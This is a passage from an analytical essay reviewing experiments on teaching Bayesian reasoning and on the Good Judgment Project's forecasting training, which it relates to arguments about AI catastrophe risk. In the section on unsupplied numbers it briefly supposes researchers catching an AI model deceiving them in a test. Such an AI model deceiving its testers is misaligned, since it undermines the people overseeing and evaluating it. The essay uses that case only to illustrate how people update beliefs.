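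The test problems gave only percentages and covered matters such as prenatal screening, paternity tests and lie detectors. Steib and colleagues accepted an answer only if it was within half a percentage point of the right one. For a student with average school grades in mathematics, their statistical model gives these shares of problems solved:

| Course | Before | Straight after | About eight weeks later |
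|---|---|---|---|
| Double tree | 15% | 72% | 57% |
| Probability tree | 15% | 58% | 38% |
| Natural frequencies only | 15% | 56% | 34% |
| Unit square | 15% | 54% | 33% |
| No course | 15% | 26% | 25% |

All four courses worked, and half an hour with the double tree worked very well. But after two months, students from the other three courses were only 8 to 13 points ahead of students who had received no training. The course on counts did no better than the usual school course on percentages, in contrast to what Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer had found. Steib and colleagues suggest that this was because only the school course had a diagram, which was designed with the help of experienced teachers.

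The students' scrap paper helps explain the losses. Eight weeks later, 78% of the probability-tree group could still draw the tree, but they solved far fewer problems than before. Many of them therefore remembered the diagram but not how to get the answer from it. In the double-tree group, only 50% still drew the diagram with counts in it, down from 79%. The unit square was the hardest to remember, and 22% of that group still used it.

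The lessons carried over to new subject matter. Law students did about as well on a medical problem as on problems from their own field, and medical students did about as well on a legal one. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues found that lessons can also carry over to harder problems. After a short lesson on problems with one test that is either positive or negative, 81% of answers were correct on problems with two tests, and 40% on problems with a test that has three possible results. In the terms used for calibration courses, this is near transfer, because the numbers and the question still come in the familiar form.

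### How much is practice

In Steib and colleagues' experiment, students who took no course still improved from 15% to 26%. They had already worked through some of the problems, which is itself a way of learning. Without an untrained group for comparison, those 11 points would have looked like an effect of the teaching.

Pighin, Ghin and Tentori (2026) studied practice directly in *Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference*. They gave 256 people in Britain four medical screening problems already stated in natural frequencies. The next day, everyone worked through six more problems and then repeated the first four. About a third of the participants only did the six problems. Another group saw the important words and numbers highlighted and learned after each answer whether it was right. The rest got the same feedback and also watched a 32-second animation that sorted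 little figures by illness and test result. Eight to ten days later, everyone did the original four problems again.

People who had only practised went from about 39% correct to 67%, and were still at 63% at the end. People given highlighting or animations went from about 40% to 64%, and were at 60% at the end. Neither kind of help gave a consistent advantage over doing more problems.

Nobody in this experiment learned Bayes' rule or saw a worked solution, so it is only weak evidence against a proper course. Every test also used the same four sets of numbers. Pighin and colleagues doubt that people remembered the numbers after a week, but admit that people may have remembered how the problems were built. In a new task at the end, those who had been working out the chance of illness after a positive test had to switch to the chance of health after a negative one, or the reverse. They did about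 as well on it, but its numbers mirrored the old ones.

The result does cast doubt on studies that test people before and after a lesson without a control group. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, gave 577 medical students an hour's training in drawing trees of counts. The students answered the same two questions before and after the training. In one, 20% of the mushrooms in a forest are red, a red mushroom has a 20% chance of being poisonous, and any other mushroom has a 5% chance. The students had to find the chance that a poisonous mushroom is red, which is 50%. The share who answered correctly rose from 36% to 64%. The other question gave counts of men and women in a choir, and the share who answered it correctly rose from 68% to 89%.

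Some of that 28-point gain probably came from practice, since the students saw the same mushroom problem twice within a couple of hours. The hour of teaching must have helped somewhat, because it covered medical tests and the students improved on mushrooms. Even so, the training only raised their performance to about the level they had already reached on the choir problem, which came with counts. Feufel and colleagues conclude that hospitals and laboratories should publish counts as well as train doctors, although the choir problem may have been easier for reasons besides its format.

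### Intelligence analysts and consistent answers

David Mandel, who later helped test the calibration course for Canadian analysts, gave 43 trainees at the Canadian Forces' school for military intelligence a tutorial on trees of counts. Before and after the tutorial, the trainees solved eight problems framed as a game show. Each problem involved a "mystery person" from one of two equally large groups, A and B. The trainees learned, for instance, that 98% of Group A and 58% of Group B had some attribute, and that this person had it. They then gave separate probabilities that the person came from Group A and from Group B.

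The correct answers here are 63% and 37%. A trainee who makes the same mistake as Eddy's physicians will answer 98% and 58%, which add up to 156%. Mandel could therefore look for errors by checking whether the two answers added up to 100%.

Three of the trainee intelligence analysts had answered 50% to most of the first set of problems, which adds up correctly but suggests they didn't know the answers. Of the remaining 40, 54% gave answers that added up on all eight problems before the tutorial, and 83% did so afterwards. Their choices also became more consistent, because of either the tutorial or the second attempt. When Mandel asked them to name the mystery person's group, the share who always picked the group they had called more probable rose from 53% to 83%.

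Mandel had no untrained group and retested people immediately, so he can't say how much of the change came from the tutorial or how long it lasted. The problems were also easy. The two groups were the same size, so ignoring the base rate, the usual mistake, didn't lead to a wrong answer. Asking for both probabilities one after the other also probably encouraged people to make them add up to 100%.

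An analyst who tells one official that an attack is 70% likely and another that there is a 50% chance of no attack has made a mistake, because the two probabilities should add up to 100%. The analyst could fix it by changing either number, but perhaps only one of those changes would bring the forecast closer to the truth.

### What students keep from ordinary lessons

Many people who use Bayesian vocabulary first learned the rule at school or university. Hoffrage, Hafenbrädl and Bouquet (2015), in *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, provide some evidence on the effects of such lessons. They gave business problems to 259 management students and 181 executives in Switzerland. In one problem, a manufacturer gets 30% of its material from supplier A, 15% of which is defective, and the rest from supplier B, 10% of which is defective. A manager picks up a defective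 item and wants to know the chance that it came from A, which is 39%.

Across four such problems, 20% of answers were right when the problems gave percentages and 39% when they gave counts. The executives did better than the students when the problems gave percentages, with 27% of answers right against 15%, but not when they gave counts.

Nearly three-fifths of the answers to the percentage versions were too low, whereas the physicians had tended to answer too high. In medical problems, a test usually detects most cases of a rare illness, so people who give the detection rate as their answer are far too high. In the supplier problem, repeating the 15% gives an answer that is far too low. Many people in both settings seem to pick one of the numbers they are given, so a general warning such as "your estimates are too high" would improve answers to the mammogram problem but worsen answers to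 the supplier problem.

Hoffrage and his co-authors asked the last 91 students what they knew of Bayes' rule. About 68% said they had been taught it, 32% said they could write it down, and 12% did so correctly. Only 20% could explain when it applies, even with very generous marking. The researchers recall a physician in an earlier study who told the experimenter, "We have learned a formula at university, but I have forgotten it."

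None of this knowledge made a statistically significant difference to how well the students solved the problems. Hoffrage and his co-authors concede that 91 people may have been too few to detect an effect, but add that an effect too small to detect in that sample may not matter much in practice. However, the study could have missed an effect large enough to matter. About 62 students had been taught the rule and 29 had not, and with groups of that size a real advantage of 15 percentage points could easily fail to reach significance. That would be nearly as large as the effect of switching from percentages to counts, which the same researchers consider important. The comparison between students who knew the formula and those who didn't is weaker still, because only 11 knew it.

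No one assigned the students at random to learn the rule, so those who remembered a lesson may have differed from the others in their schools or their interest in mathematics. The survey does show that a person's report of having been taught Bayes' rule is poor evidence that they can state it. Hoffrage and his co-authors blame the textbooks, nearly all of which teach the formula with percentages. They point out that Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's trainees got twice as many answers right when they learned to convert the percentages to counts.

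### Statistics and everyday arguments

All these experiments test people on problems that are clearly exercises. Arguments about AI do not come with a stated base rate, and a person has to notice that a statistical idea applies before using it. *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems* (Fong, Krantz and Nisbett, 1986) offers the best evidence that teaching can help people notice this.

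The training covered the law of large numbers, which holds that a large random sample is likely to resemble the population more closely than a small one. Like Bayes' rule, it concerns how much to learn from evidence. The 347 participants were adults and high-school students from the New Jersey suburbs. Some read an explanation and watched an experimenter draw red and blue gumballs from a glass urn in samples of 1, 4 and 25. Some read three everyday examples with the answers explained. Some got both, in a session of about 25 minutes, and others got no training.

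Everyone then wrote answers to everyday problems that didn't ask for a calculation. In one, a man called Keith plays two slot machines for a few minutes a day, winning on the right-hand one and losing on the left-hand one. An old man who has played them for years has told him the right-hand machine is fixed against players, but Keith decides the old man is wrong. A person who thinks statistically will object that Keith has seen only a handful of plays, while someone who doesn't may wonder whether the old man was lying.

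Untrained people used a statistical idea in 42% of their answers, compared with about 55% after the gumballs or the examples alone and 64% after both. Among the answers that used a statistical idea, the share that used it correctly rose from 54% to 71%, so good statistical answers went from about 23% of the total to about 46%.

All the worked examples dealt with things people can measure, such as sports results and grades, but they helped just as much on problems about personal taste, such as whether a student will like one college more than another. Across all the groups, people used a statistical idea in 75% of answers about obvious chance events and in only 33% of answers about matters of taste. Once they had thought of the idea, they applied it about equally well in both. The hard part was noticing that it applied, which is also where Babadimas and colleagues thought their petroleum engineers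 had failed.

To check whether trained people were just trying to please the experimenter, Fong and colleagues gave one group only a one-sentence definition of the law of large numbers and a brief example. That group did no better than people who had been told nothing. This suggests that picking up "prior" and "update" from a forum may not improve someone's judgment either.

The trained groups took the test straight after the lesson, with a note saying that the law of large numbers might help on many of the problems, which people in an argument don't get. In another experiment, Fong and colleagues found that formal teaching in statistics helped people even when they were tested entirely outside the setting of their training. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, later studied graduate students in four subjects and found that training in psychology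 and medicine had large effects on reasoning about everyday events. Years of using statistics on real cases may give people practice in noticing where it applies, and a short course can't offer much of that practice.

This is good evidence for far transfer, but it concerns how people reasoned, not whether they were right. A coder who did not know who had been trained judged whether each answer made sensible use of statistics, and nobody compared probabilities with outcomes. An answer that points out a small sample is usually better than one that doesn't, but this evidence doesn't show how much noticing such things improves a person's forecasts.

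### When nobody supplies the numbers

Anyone who works the mammogram problem correctly gets 7.8%, because the problem gives a base rate and two likelihoods. Suppose two doctors had to estimate those numbers themselves. The first believes that 10 in 1,000 women of this age have cancer and that 9.6% of healthy women test positive. The second believes that 100 in 1,000 have cancer and that 2% of healthy women test positive. Both accept that the test detects 80% of cancers. The first doctor expects 8 true positives and 95 false ones, and tells the patient that her chance of having cancer is 8%. The second expects 80 true positives and 18 false ones, and tells her it is 82%.

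Both doctors would get full marks in any of the courses above, so another lesson in Bayes' rule would not reduce their disagreement. Hospital records would reduce it, because someone can use them to count how many women have cancer and how often the test is wrong.

People who disagree about AI catastrophe are in the same position as the two doctors, but they have no records to consult. They disagree about the base rate because they disagree about which cases to count. One person starts from past technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity. Another starts from cases in which a more capable species displaced a less capable one. They also disagree about the likelihoods. Suppose researchers catch an AI model deceiving them in a test. A pessimist may think this is five times as probable if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it is not. A sceptic may think that researchers who look hard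 enough will find some deception either way, so the ratio is barely above 1. If the pessimist began at 20% and the sceptic at 1%, the pessimist moves to 56% and the sceptic stays at about 1%. They are now further apart after seeing the same evidence, although neither has made an error that a teacher could mark.

Restating the problem in counts doesn't help with AI risk. Natural frequencies are easy to use because they resemble what a person would see by meeting cases one at a time. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues note that people and animals often come close to Bayes' rule when they learn this way. A doctor could in principle meet 1,000 patients, but no one has observed 1,000 worlds like ours, so saying that AI destroys humanity in 100 of them only rewrites "10%" in a form that looks more like data. A longer calculation, such as one that multiplies several disputed probabilities, has the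 same weakness at every step.

Students of Bayes' rule learn to ask how likely the evidence would be if their hypothesis were false, which is useful even without agreed numbers. Eddy's physicians considered how well the evidence fitted one hypothesis and forgot the other. People make the same mistake about AI when they argue that a system is dangerous because it behaved deceptively, as a dangerous system would. Someone who has learned the rule knows to ask how often a harmless system would do the same. In the experiment by Steib and colleagues, all the courses made this confusion less common straight after the lesson, and the three that taught a diagram reduced it more than the one that taught counts alone.

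The exercises also fix the list of possibilities in advance. In the mammogram problem, the woman either has cancer or doesn't, and no test result can add a third option. Mandel points out that new information sometimes changes the hypotheses themselves, and that the usual way of applying Bayes' rule does not cover such cases. When a researcher resigns, an observer may divide her belief between "the company concealed a safety incident" and "nothing is wrong", then learn that the researcher left over a military contract the observer had never heard of. She now has to assign a probability to a possibility her prior left out, and she can't work out what it should be from the arithmetic she learned on mammograms.

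## The Good Judgment Project's one-hour training experiment

Between 2011 and 2015, a research team called the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some volunteers to receive less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning. The team then scored volunteers' forecasts on questions that nobody could answer yet, such as whether a government would fall by a certain date. Random assignment and scoring against events are two of the features of good evidence, although the questions ran for months rather than decades.

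### The tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid five university teams to compete to give the most accurate probabilities. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania, led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that thousands of the project's volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 questions. The questions included whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 2012 and whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date.

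Volunteers chose which questions to answer and could change their forecasts until a question closed. The project scored them on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2, on which a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. It averaged each person's scores over every day a question was open, which rewarded being right early. Because some people might pick easy questions, the researchers also compared each score with the average score on the same question.

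In the first year, the project randomly divided 1,593 volunteers into nine groups of about 177, according to *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014). Three groups got no training, three got training in probability, and three got training in thinking through scenarios. Within each set of three, members of one group worked alone, members of another worked alone but saw the spread of other people's forecasts, and members of the third worked in teams of up to 25.

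All the volunteers had at least a bachelor's degree and had taken about two hours of psychological and political tests to join. Most were men, and *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* describes them as above average in intelligence and political knowledge. They don't represent the public well, but they probably resemble the people who learn to talk about priors and credences out of interest.

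The project beat its rivals by a wide margin every year, and its best method of combining forecasts did up to 60% better than the plain average of a comparison group's forecasts. Training was only a small part of that success. The project also picked out its most accurate forecasters, put people in teams, and gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. The effect of training can be measured only by comparing trained and untrained volunteers.

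### What CHAMPS KNOW covers

The probability module in the first year took about 45 minutes and included questions to check that people had understood it. Its authors summed it up in the acronym CHAMP, for comparison classes, historical trends, averaging, mathematical models and predictable biases. They revised it as they watched what the best forecasters did. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, list the ten principles that the course had reached by the third year, under the acronym CHAMPS KNOW:

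- *Comparison classes:* find out how often similar events have happened.
- *Hunt* for the right information.
- *Adjust* and update forecasts when appropriate.
- *Mathematical* and statistical models: use them where they exist.
- *Post-mortem* analysis: go back over a forecast once the result is in.
- *Select* the right questions to answer, which became a rule about how much effort to give each question in year 4.
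- *Know* the power players and their preferences.
- *Norms* and protocols of institutions.
- *Other* perspectives should inform forecasts.
- *Wildcards*, accidents and black swans.

Two of the ten correspond to parts of Bayes' rule. A comparison class supplies a prior, and the advice on updating was to move a forecast according to how much the new evidence proved. That is the idea of a likelihood ratio, though the training didn't use the term. The other eight could be taught just as well without mentioning Bayes. The first year's acronym had no letter for updating.

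Chang and colleagues illustrate the use of comparison classes with US intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 invasion. At the time, 26 of 194 countries, or about 13%, had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, as did 3 of the 18 countries in the Middle East, or 17%. Chang and colleagues found no record of analysts considering such a rate, and policymakers treated the analysts' conclusions as nearly certain. By Bayes' rule, getting from 13% to 95% would have required evidence about 120 times as likely if Iraq had the weapons as if it didn't. Trainees could benefit from the example without doing this calculation, as long as they noticed that 13% is far from certain.

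The experiment tested whether learning a set of forecasting habits helps people who are already giving numbers. Both trained and untrained volunteers had to state probabilities and have them scored, so the experiment can't show whether committing to numbers improves judgment, and it didn't test the vocabulary either.

### Four years of scores

Chang and colleagues compared trained and untrained people who worked alone and answered more than 30 questions in a year:

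| Year | Training | People | Average Brier score | Gain over no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 152 | 0.42 | |
| 1 | Probability | 119 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1 | Scenario | 113 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2 | None | 194 | 0.39 | |
| 2 | Combined course | 205 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | None | 116 | 0.34 | |
| 3 | CHAMPS KNOW | 97 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | None | 131 | 0.38 | |
| 4 | CHAMPS KNOW | 102 | 0.35 | 7% |

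The trained groups did better every year, and none of the four results looks like chance on its own.

The paper's abstract gives gains of 6 to 11%, but its text and table both give 12% for year 2. The rounded average scores support the higher figure, since a fall from 0.39 to 0.34 is about 13%. The correct range is therefore 6 to 12%.

The other inconsistency, in the year 4 results, looks worse. The text gives the trained group 131 people and a standardized score of −0.01, and the control group 102 people and a score of −0.08. Lower scores are better, so these numbers would mean the control group did better, yet the same sentence reports a 7% improvement from training. The table has the two groups' numbers the other way round, and it must be right, because a separate breakdown of that year's newcomers lists 119 untrained people, more than the 102 that the text gives for the whole control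 group.

The gain from training is about the same as the difference between two perfectly calibrated people, one who gives the likelier answer 70% on every question and one who gives it 75%. The first would score 0.42, the same as the untrained group in year 1, and the second about 0.38, the same as the trained groups. That is a good improvement for 45 minutes of training, but smaller than the gain from waiting for news. On questions that stayed open for at least a month, untrained people working alone averaged 0.44 in the first week and 0.31 in the last.

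Mellers and colleagues found in 2014 that the course improved both calibration and resolution, with stronger statistical evidence for the gain in resolution. That made it more useful than the usual calibration course, which mostly teaches people to be less confident. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* studied forecasters from this same tournament, and they had little overconfidence to correct. Looking up how often coups succeed or ceasefires hold teaches forecasters about the subject, which may be why the course improved resolution, as Stone and Opel's art history lecture did.

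Practice alone did much less than training. Untrained volunteers who had already spent a year in the tournament, with their scores on display, did no better in year 2 than untrained newcomers, and in year 3 they did 9% worse. This isn't a clean test of experience, because the project had moved its best 2% of forecasters into separate teams of superforecasters, and some of the year 3 "newcomers" had forecast for rival teams. Still, the results don't support the idea that people improve simply by making predictions and seeing how they turn out.

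### Whether the Bayesian parts did the work

Among the people Chang and colleagues studied, scenario training worked as well as probability training, which makes it hard to credit Bayes' rule with the gains. Scenario training, known by the acronym QUEST, told people to question views, use plausible best and worst cases, explore assumptions, consider several of them, and take heed of biases. Its designers modelled it on training that intelligence analysts already received. It mentioned probabilities, mainly to warn people that the chances of all possible outcomes must add up to 100%, but it did not teach them to start from base rates.

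Probability training beat scenario training in the larger sample that Mellers and colleagues used, which included people in teams and people who could see others' forecasts. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in forty. They also report scores separately for the three ways of working, in the first week, the middle two weeks and the last week of each question. Probability training did better in eight of these nine comparisons and tied in the other. In the middle weeks, scenario training had almost no effect. People in teams scored 0.33 with it and 0.33 without it, against 0.30 with probability training.

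The probability course probably taught something that the scenario course didn't. Base rates are the obvious candidate, but the course also taught people to average several estimates and to look for existing polls and models, and the project never tested these separately. Chang and colleagues explain that they built the course to win a tournament, so they included whatever seemed likely to help.

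In year 4 they tried to find out which principles mattered by adding check boxes. When trained forecasters explained a forecast, they could tick any of the ten principles they had used. The volunteers submitted 6,714 explanations and ticked at least one box on 69% of them. These are the average scores, where lower is again better:

| Box ticked | Explanations | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 580 | 0.17 |
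| Mathematical and statistical models | 453 | 0.26 |
| Select the right questions | 330 | 0.26 |
| Know the power players | 1,506 | 0.36 |
| Hunt for the right information | 2,992 | 0.38 |
| Wildcards | 400 | 0.40 |
| Adjust and update | 1,239 | 0.44 |
| Norms of institutions | 847 | 0.44 |
| Other perspectives | 531 | 0.63 |
| Post-mortem | 88 | 1.04 |
| No box | 2,087 | 0.37 |
| Untrained forecasters | 6,622 | 0.49 |

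When Chang and colleagues analysed all ten boxes together, only the box for comparison classes was associated with significantly better accuracy. The box for updating, the other Bayesian principle, wasn't associated with better or worse accuracy.

This is weak evidence about what caused the gains, because forecasters decided for themselves when to tick a box. Better forecasters may tick "comparison classes" more often. People may also use a base rate when a good one is easy to find and they already feel sure of the answer. And a tick doesn't prove that the principle shaped the forecast, since someone can settle on a number by instinct and find a comparison afterwards.

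The post-mortem row shows that the boxes can be misleading. Those explanations have by far the worst scores, but reviewing mistakes is unlikely to make people forecast badly. Chang and colleagues point out that people usually hold a post-mortem after getting something wrong. Explanations with no box ticked also scored slightly better than those with at least one, 0.37 against 0.42. The comparison-class figure therefore can't be taken as proof that base rates help, because by the same reasoning this gap would prove that using the course's principles in general does harm.

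Comparison classes also can't easily account for the whole effect. Trained forecasters ticked the comparison-class box on fewer than one in eleven explanations. Excluding those 580 explanations would raise the trained group's average from about 0.40 to 0.43, leaving three-quarters of the gap with the untrained group. Some people surely used base rates without ticking the box, so the true share could be larger. But if we use the check boxes as evidence that base rates helped, they are also evidence that something else did.

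### Effort and dropout

The untrained volunteers got no substitute course, so the trained ones may have done better partly because they were taught something, regardless of what it was. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run prospects of AI, raised this possibility in a review of the project. The trained volunteers did return to their questions more often. They made an average of 1.58 forecasts per question in year 1, compared with 1.35 for the untrained, and 4.27 in year 3, compared with 1.90.

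Chang and colleagues tested how much of the benefit came from this extra attention. They write that it explained part of the effect in three of the four years, but their results support this only for years 1 and 3. Even in year 1, it accounted for only about a sixth of the difference. In year 4, trained people reported spending no more time on forecasting than untrained people (3.7 hours a week against 4.1), so if the course worked by making people try harder, the extra effort took no extra time.

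Dropout is a more serious worry. Chang and colleagues excluded anyone who answered 30 questions or fewer, reasoning that these people had forfeited their payment and were probably not taking the task seriously. But they applied this rule after the training, and the training affected who passed. If the year 1 groups began near the average size of 177, about 86% of the untrained people who worked alone passed, compared with only about two-thirds of the trained people. Mellers and colleagues confirm that trained people attempted fewer questions that year. The course may have taught them to be choosy about questions, or the less committed ones may have given up after 45 minutes of instruction. In the second case, the trained group would look more accurate even if nobody had learned anything.

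Two facts count against this explanation. Mellers and colleagues kept nearly all 1,593 people in their year 1 analysis and still found a clear benefit from training. In year 2, 205 trained and 194 untrained people passed the threshold, out of slightly more than 200 who began in each group. The rule removed hardly anyone that year, yet the gain was the largest of the four. Some people in the untrained group had also taken scenario training the year before, which would have made the gain look smaller.

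Most people in year 2 were returning from year 1, however, and the project kept them in the same condition. Only those who had met the first year's threshold could come back. A difference between the groups that began with dropout in year 1 could therefore have carried over. Newcomers avoid that problem, because the project had only just assigned them at random. Chang and colleagues report their results separately:

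| Year | Untrained newcomers | Trained newcomers | Gain | Chance of a gap this large with no real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46 | 52 | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 60 | 44 | 3% | 30% |
| 4 | 119 | 88 | 7% | 6% |

No single year's result is significant at the 5% level, but all three are in the same direction and two come close, so luck is unlikely to explain the three together. The 30-question rule still applies to these newcomers.

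### What a reanalysis of newcomers found

In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), including Tetlock, again studied newcomers to the same tournament. They mainly studied whether forecasters' written reasoning predicts their accuracy, using an AI model to score each explanation for sixty patterns of reasoning. In an appendix, they used the random assignment to see whether training changed those patterns, comparing 214 trained and 199 untrained newcomers from years 2 to 4.

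Training changed the explanations people wrote. Trained newcomers averaged 42.5 words per explanation, compared with 29.0 for the untrained. Even after an adjustment for length, their explanations scored higher on five patterns, which roughly match what the course had told them to do: statistical reasoning, mixing statistics with causal explanation, good forecasting practice, use of easily found news or data, and reliance on facts.

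But the trained group's forecasts were not more accurate. The two groups' average scores were nearly identical, at −0.12 for the trained and −0.13 for the untrained on a scale where higher is better. The gap divided by the typical spread among individuals, a measure called *d*, was 0.01. If training did nothing, a gap at least that large would arise by chance 89% of the time. In year 2 alone the trained group was ahead by 0.34, but the sample was too small to rule out luck.

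The trained people included more base rates and facts in their explanations than the other group did, but that was no reason to trust their numbers more. Of the tournament's findings, this comes closest to showing that training can make forecasts sound more rigorous without making them better.

The later result does not disprove the earlier one, because the two analyses measured different people in different ways. Chang and colleagues studied people who worked alone and answered more than 30 questions, whether or not they explained themselves. Karvetski and colleagues scored written explanations, using only those of at least ten words on yes-or-no questions, and in year 4 about a quarter of forecasters wrote no explanations. The two samples of newcomers are similar in size, with 409 in the earlier paper and 413 in the later one, but they can't be the same people, because the later sample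 has 30 more trained newcomers and 26 fewer untrained ones.

The 30-question rule may have exaggerated the benefit of training by keeping only the most diligent trained people. The ten-word rule could have hidden a real benefit. Training encouraged people to write, so the untrained people who wrote full explanations anyway may have been keener than the trained people they were compared with.

The scores in the reanalysis were probably also noisier. Judging by the year 2 figures, individuals' scores varied more than four times as much as in the 2016 paper, though the two papers may not have standardized them the same way. A person who answers five questions is much more likely to get an extreme score by luck than someone who answers fifty. When luck adds to the spread of scores, *d* shrinks even if the training helps just as much.

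Still, the two results are hard to reconcile fully. With groups of this size, a *d* of 0.01 is compatible with a true effect of up to about 0.2, while the newcomers' scores in the 2016 paper imply effects of about 0.2 to 0.35. Most plausibly, the course had a real benefit in the first two years, where the evidence is strongest, and a small benefit or none for people who joined later. Karvetski and colleagues' comparison was exploratory and can't settle the matter. They call for a new experiment, planned in advance to measure training, written reasoning and accuracy together.

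### A second tournament

In 2019, IARPA ran another tournament to see whether statistical models could help people forecast better. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of a different course in that tournament. The researchers recruited 547 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, and required them to make at least five forecasts a week. They randomly assigned some to about 30 minutes of training in the form of a cartoon story, and the others to read popular articles about forecasting that contained no advice on accuracy.

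This design addresses one doubt about the earlier experiment, because both groups had to sit through something. The researchers also checked that the trained people were not already more accurate before the training. Afterwards the trained group was more accurate by a *d* of 0.56, about as large as the effect in the Good Judgment Project's best year.

The replication is not fully independent, since Pavel Atanasov, who co-wrote it, had helped write the earlier project's training materials. The course also taught people when to trust statistical models' forecasts, which some of them could see on the screen, so some of the benefit may have come from better use of the models. People who saw an animated version of the course forecast significantly better than people who saw a static one. If animation can improve accuracy, holding people's attention is part of what makes such training work, and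 people who read the same advice in a long essay may benefit less.

### From months to decades

Questions in the first two years of the Good Judgment Project stayed open for 102 days on average, and none stayed open longer than 418 days. Questions in the 2019 tournament averaged 87 days. A question about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2070 stays open more than 150 times as long as either average.

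AI Impacts reviewed the project to learn how to forecast advanced AI. It concluded that the results don't directly show how predictable AI developments are, or how well base rates work for forecasting them. It still recommended the project's methods, because they seem to be general truth-finding skills rather than tricks for short-term politics. People who did well on one kind of question tended to do well on others, even though topics ranged from elections to epidemics.

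That is a fair argument for expecting some transfer between subjects, but a weaker one for expecting transfer to longer horizons, because the questions all had the same short horizon. Most governments and borders stay the same over three months, so a forecaster who has learned to respect the base rate will beat one who overreacts to the news. Over fifty years, things that rarely happen in any one quarter become likely, and the conditions that produced the base rate may disappear. AI Impacts itself notes that political events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much harder to predict at five, ten or twenty.

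The questions also suited the method. IARPA chose questions whose sensible answers lay between about 10% and 90%, and for most of them a diligent person could find something to count. In their 2019 chapter, Mellers and colleagues defend putting probabilities on events with no reference class, such as a cyberattack that leaves the United States defenceless, and say that Bayesian methods allow it. But their course told people to begin with several reference classes, which is good advice when such classes exist. The experiment has no results for events without them.

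In September 2011, during its first year, the project asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, which was how often such deaths had occurred in four-month periods, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks went by. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the project counted this as a yes. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone, although the teams had probably reasoned better. These are roughly the scores they would have got by forecasting 15% and 19% throughout. One such surprise made little difference to anyone's average over the nearly two hundred questions in the first two years, but AI catastrophe is a single question, with no others to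 average it against.

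## What accurate forecasters write and how they revise

Nobody has a track record of forecasting AI catastrophe, so people tend to judge estimates of it by the reasoning behind them. Researchers can test how well that works using the Good Judgment Project's records, because its volunteers often explained their forecasts in writing and the forecasts could later be checked against events. The records also show how the volunteers revised their forecasts, so researchers can compare those revisions with what Bayes' rule would allow.

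### Scoring the explanations

Karvetski and colleagues compared trained and untrained newcomers in a side analysis. Their main study used 55,463 explanations from the tournament, each at least ten words long and the first that a volunteer gave on a yes-or-no question. The median length was 35 words. They gave GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, each explanation with the question, the volunteer's forecast and descriptions of sixty patterns of reasoning. The model scored each pattern 0 if it was absent, 1 if there was some sign of it and 2 if it was clearly present. "Statistical reasoning" meant using past cases or data, perhaps to work out a base rate, and "simplification bias" meant reducing a complicated situation to a simple story. The researchers had written down in advance which patterns they expected to correlate with accuracy.

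They then combined the marks into one score, using a statistical method that gives more weight to patterns that predict accuracy and drops those that add little. They worked out the weights on four-fifths of the data, tested them on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every fifth.

The overall score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast and at 0.51 with a person's average accuracy over a season. Squaring these correlations shows that the score accounts for about 4% of the variation in accuracy among forecasts and 26% among people. The gap is mostly due to luck. A sensible forecast of 10% looks bad one time in ten, and averaging over many questions reduces that noise. Readers can therefore learn a fair amount about a forecaster from a season's worth of explanations, but little about whether a single forecast is good from the explanation attached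 to it.

Better forecasts tended to come with explanations that gave checkable facts, described the situation concretely, and considered how much time was left on the question. Their wording also tended to match the number, so that someone who wrote "very unlikely" didn't then enter 40%. Worse forecasts tended to come with explanations that relied on gut feeling, expressed extreme confidence, oversimplified, spoke in vague generalities, or mentioned only evidence for the favoured outcome. Of the 36 patterns clearly linked to a person's accuracy, 34 went in the direction the researchers had predicted. In one of the two exceptions, forecasters who complained that the situation was too complex to forecast were slightly more accurate, though the researchers had expected them to be less accurate.

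These patterns are signs of accuracy, but copying them may not make anyone more accurate. Agreeing with a teammate had one of the largest positive weights in the score for people, but only team members could do it, and the project's teams forecast better than people working alone. Attention to the time remaining probably helped because most questions were about whether something would happen by a certain date, and usually it didn't. That lesson helps much less with a question that stays open for fifty years.

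The study did not test Bayesian vocabulary itself, because none of the sixty patterns was the use of words such as "prior" or "likelihood ratio". It also provides little evidence about some features that make arguments about AI look rigorous: breaking a problem into parts and combining the answers, testing how much a conclusion depends on its assumptions, and stating a level of confidence for each step. Each appeared in fewer than 1% of the explanations, so the researchers had to drop them from the analysis.

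GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, so its scores for the explanations may have been influenced by how the events of 2011 to 2015 turned out. Karvetski and colleagues checked by applying the same weights to 42,809 explanations from a newer experiment, whose questions resolved in the summer of 2025. The correlations were 0.16 for forecasts and 0.46 for people, nearly as high as before, so the presence of outcomes in the training data can't explain much of the original result.

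### Weak forecasts are easier to spot than good ones

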